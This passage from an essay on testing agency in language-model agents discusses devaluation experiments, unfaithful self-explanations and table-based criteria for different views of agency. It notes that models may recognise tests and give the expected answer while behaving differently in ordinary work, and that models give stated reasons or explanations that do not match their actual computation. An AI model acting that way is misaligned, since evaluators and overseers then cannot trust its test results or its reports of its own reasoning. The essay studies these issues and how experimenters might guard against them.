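Language models have read about many of the tests that researchers want to give them. Unlike a rat, a language model has probably seen a description of the devaluation experiment, including which response counts as goal-directed. It might recognise the vouchers and give that response, then ignore a similar change in ordinary work. Experimenters can reduce this problem by hiding the test among real jobs and using unfamiliar rewards. Altering an internal state protects better, because the model can't prepare for a change that doesn't appear in its text.

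Asking the agent why it acted is even less reliable. Anthropic's researchers also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. It had learned to explain addition from human text and had separately learned another way to perform it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the impression that fluent text comes from a mind to the habit of seeing faces in clouds. It concludes that the text alone is not enough to justify the impression, not that every such impression is mistaken.

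The reasons a model writes down before it acts may not be what causes the action either. In the experiment by Everitt and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, correctly wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then didn't take them. *Position* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reasoning of such agents is typically constructed afterwards from patterns in language. It answers the objection that people rationalise too by saying that human justifications still depend on an inner model of causes, memories and values, which language models lack. The experiment with rhymes is a reason to doubt such a sweeping claim, because the researchers found an inner plan and showed that it had effects. Whether a written reason guides an action has to be tested case by case, for instance by editing the reason and watching what the agent does next.

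An agent may also pass the voucher test once and fail when somebody rewords the instructions. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that language-model agents inherit the unpredictability of the models inside them, and that people should not assume these agents can sustain coherent goals. A single pass would therefore prove little, and experimenters would have to repeat the test with different wording, different jobs and longer delays between the notice and the choice.

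Even perfect results might not satisfy someone who thinks agency requires a living body. The rat's food lost its value because it made the rat ill, whereas the voucher was devalued by a notice, and the agent is no worse off if it collects devalued vouchers. Devaluation tests can't settle whether this difference matters, because they show whether an action depends on the value of its outcome but not why the outcome has value for the agent.

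### What each view would accept as a positive result

| View | Result it would accept |
|---|---|
| Capability claim | Removing a human-like mechanism from a system ruins its performance, and only restoring that mechanism repairs it |
| Constitutive claim, if agency requires human-like intentions | An inner state guides action in the same way as a human intention, including how the agent keeps to it and gives it up |
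| Constitutive claim, if agency requires a living body | No result from a software agent, only from a system that maintains itself and acts to do so |
| Functional view | Changing one inner state changes what the agent does, plans and reports, all in ways that fit the change |
| Engineering view | Training improves performance on new tasks, whatever the inner cause |
| Convergence claim | Systems that nobody designed to plan or to form goals turn out to use such states, preferably without having learned from human text |

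Evidence for the functional view does not necessarily support the capability claim. If researchers suppressed a plan inside an agent and its performance collapsed, they would have shown that the agent needs plans. They would still have to show that a less human kind of plan would not be enough, perhaps by training other systems to perform equally well and comparing their internal workings.

The knowledge claim is easier to test. The Sokoban network acquired a planning mechanism that its developers had not designed and that researchers worked out only later, by examining the trained network. A defender of the claim can reply that planning how to move boxes around a warehouse is a small part of volition. To refute the claim for other parts, such as commitment or self-control, researchers would have to find a mechanism that arose in the same way and show that altering it changes the agent's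 behaviour.
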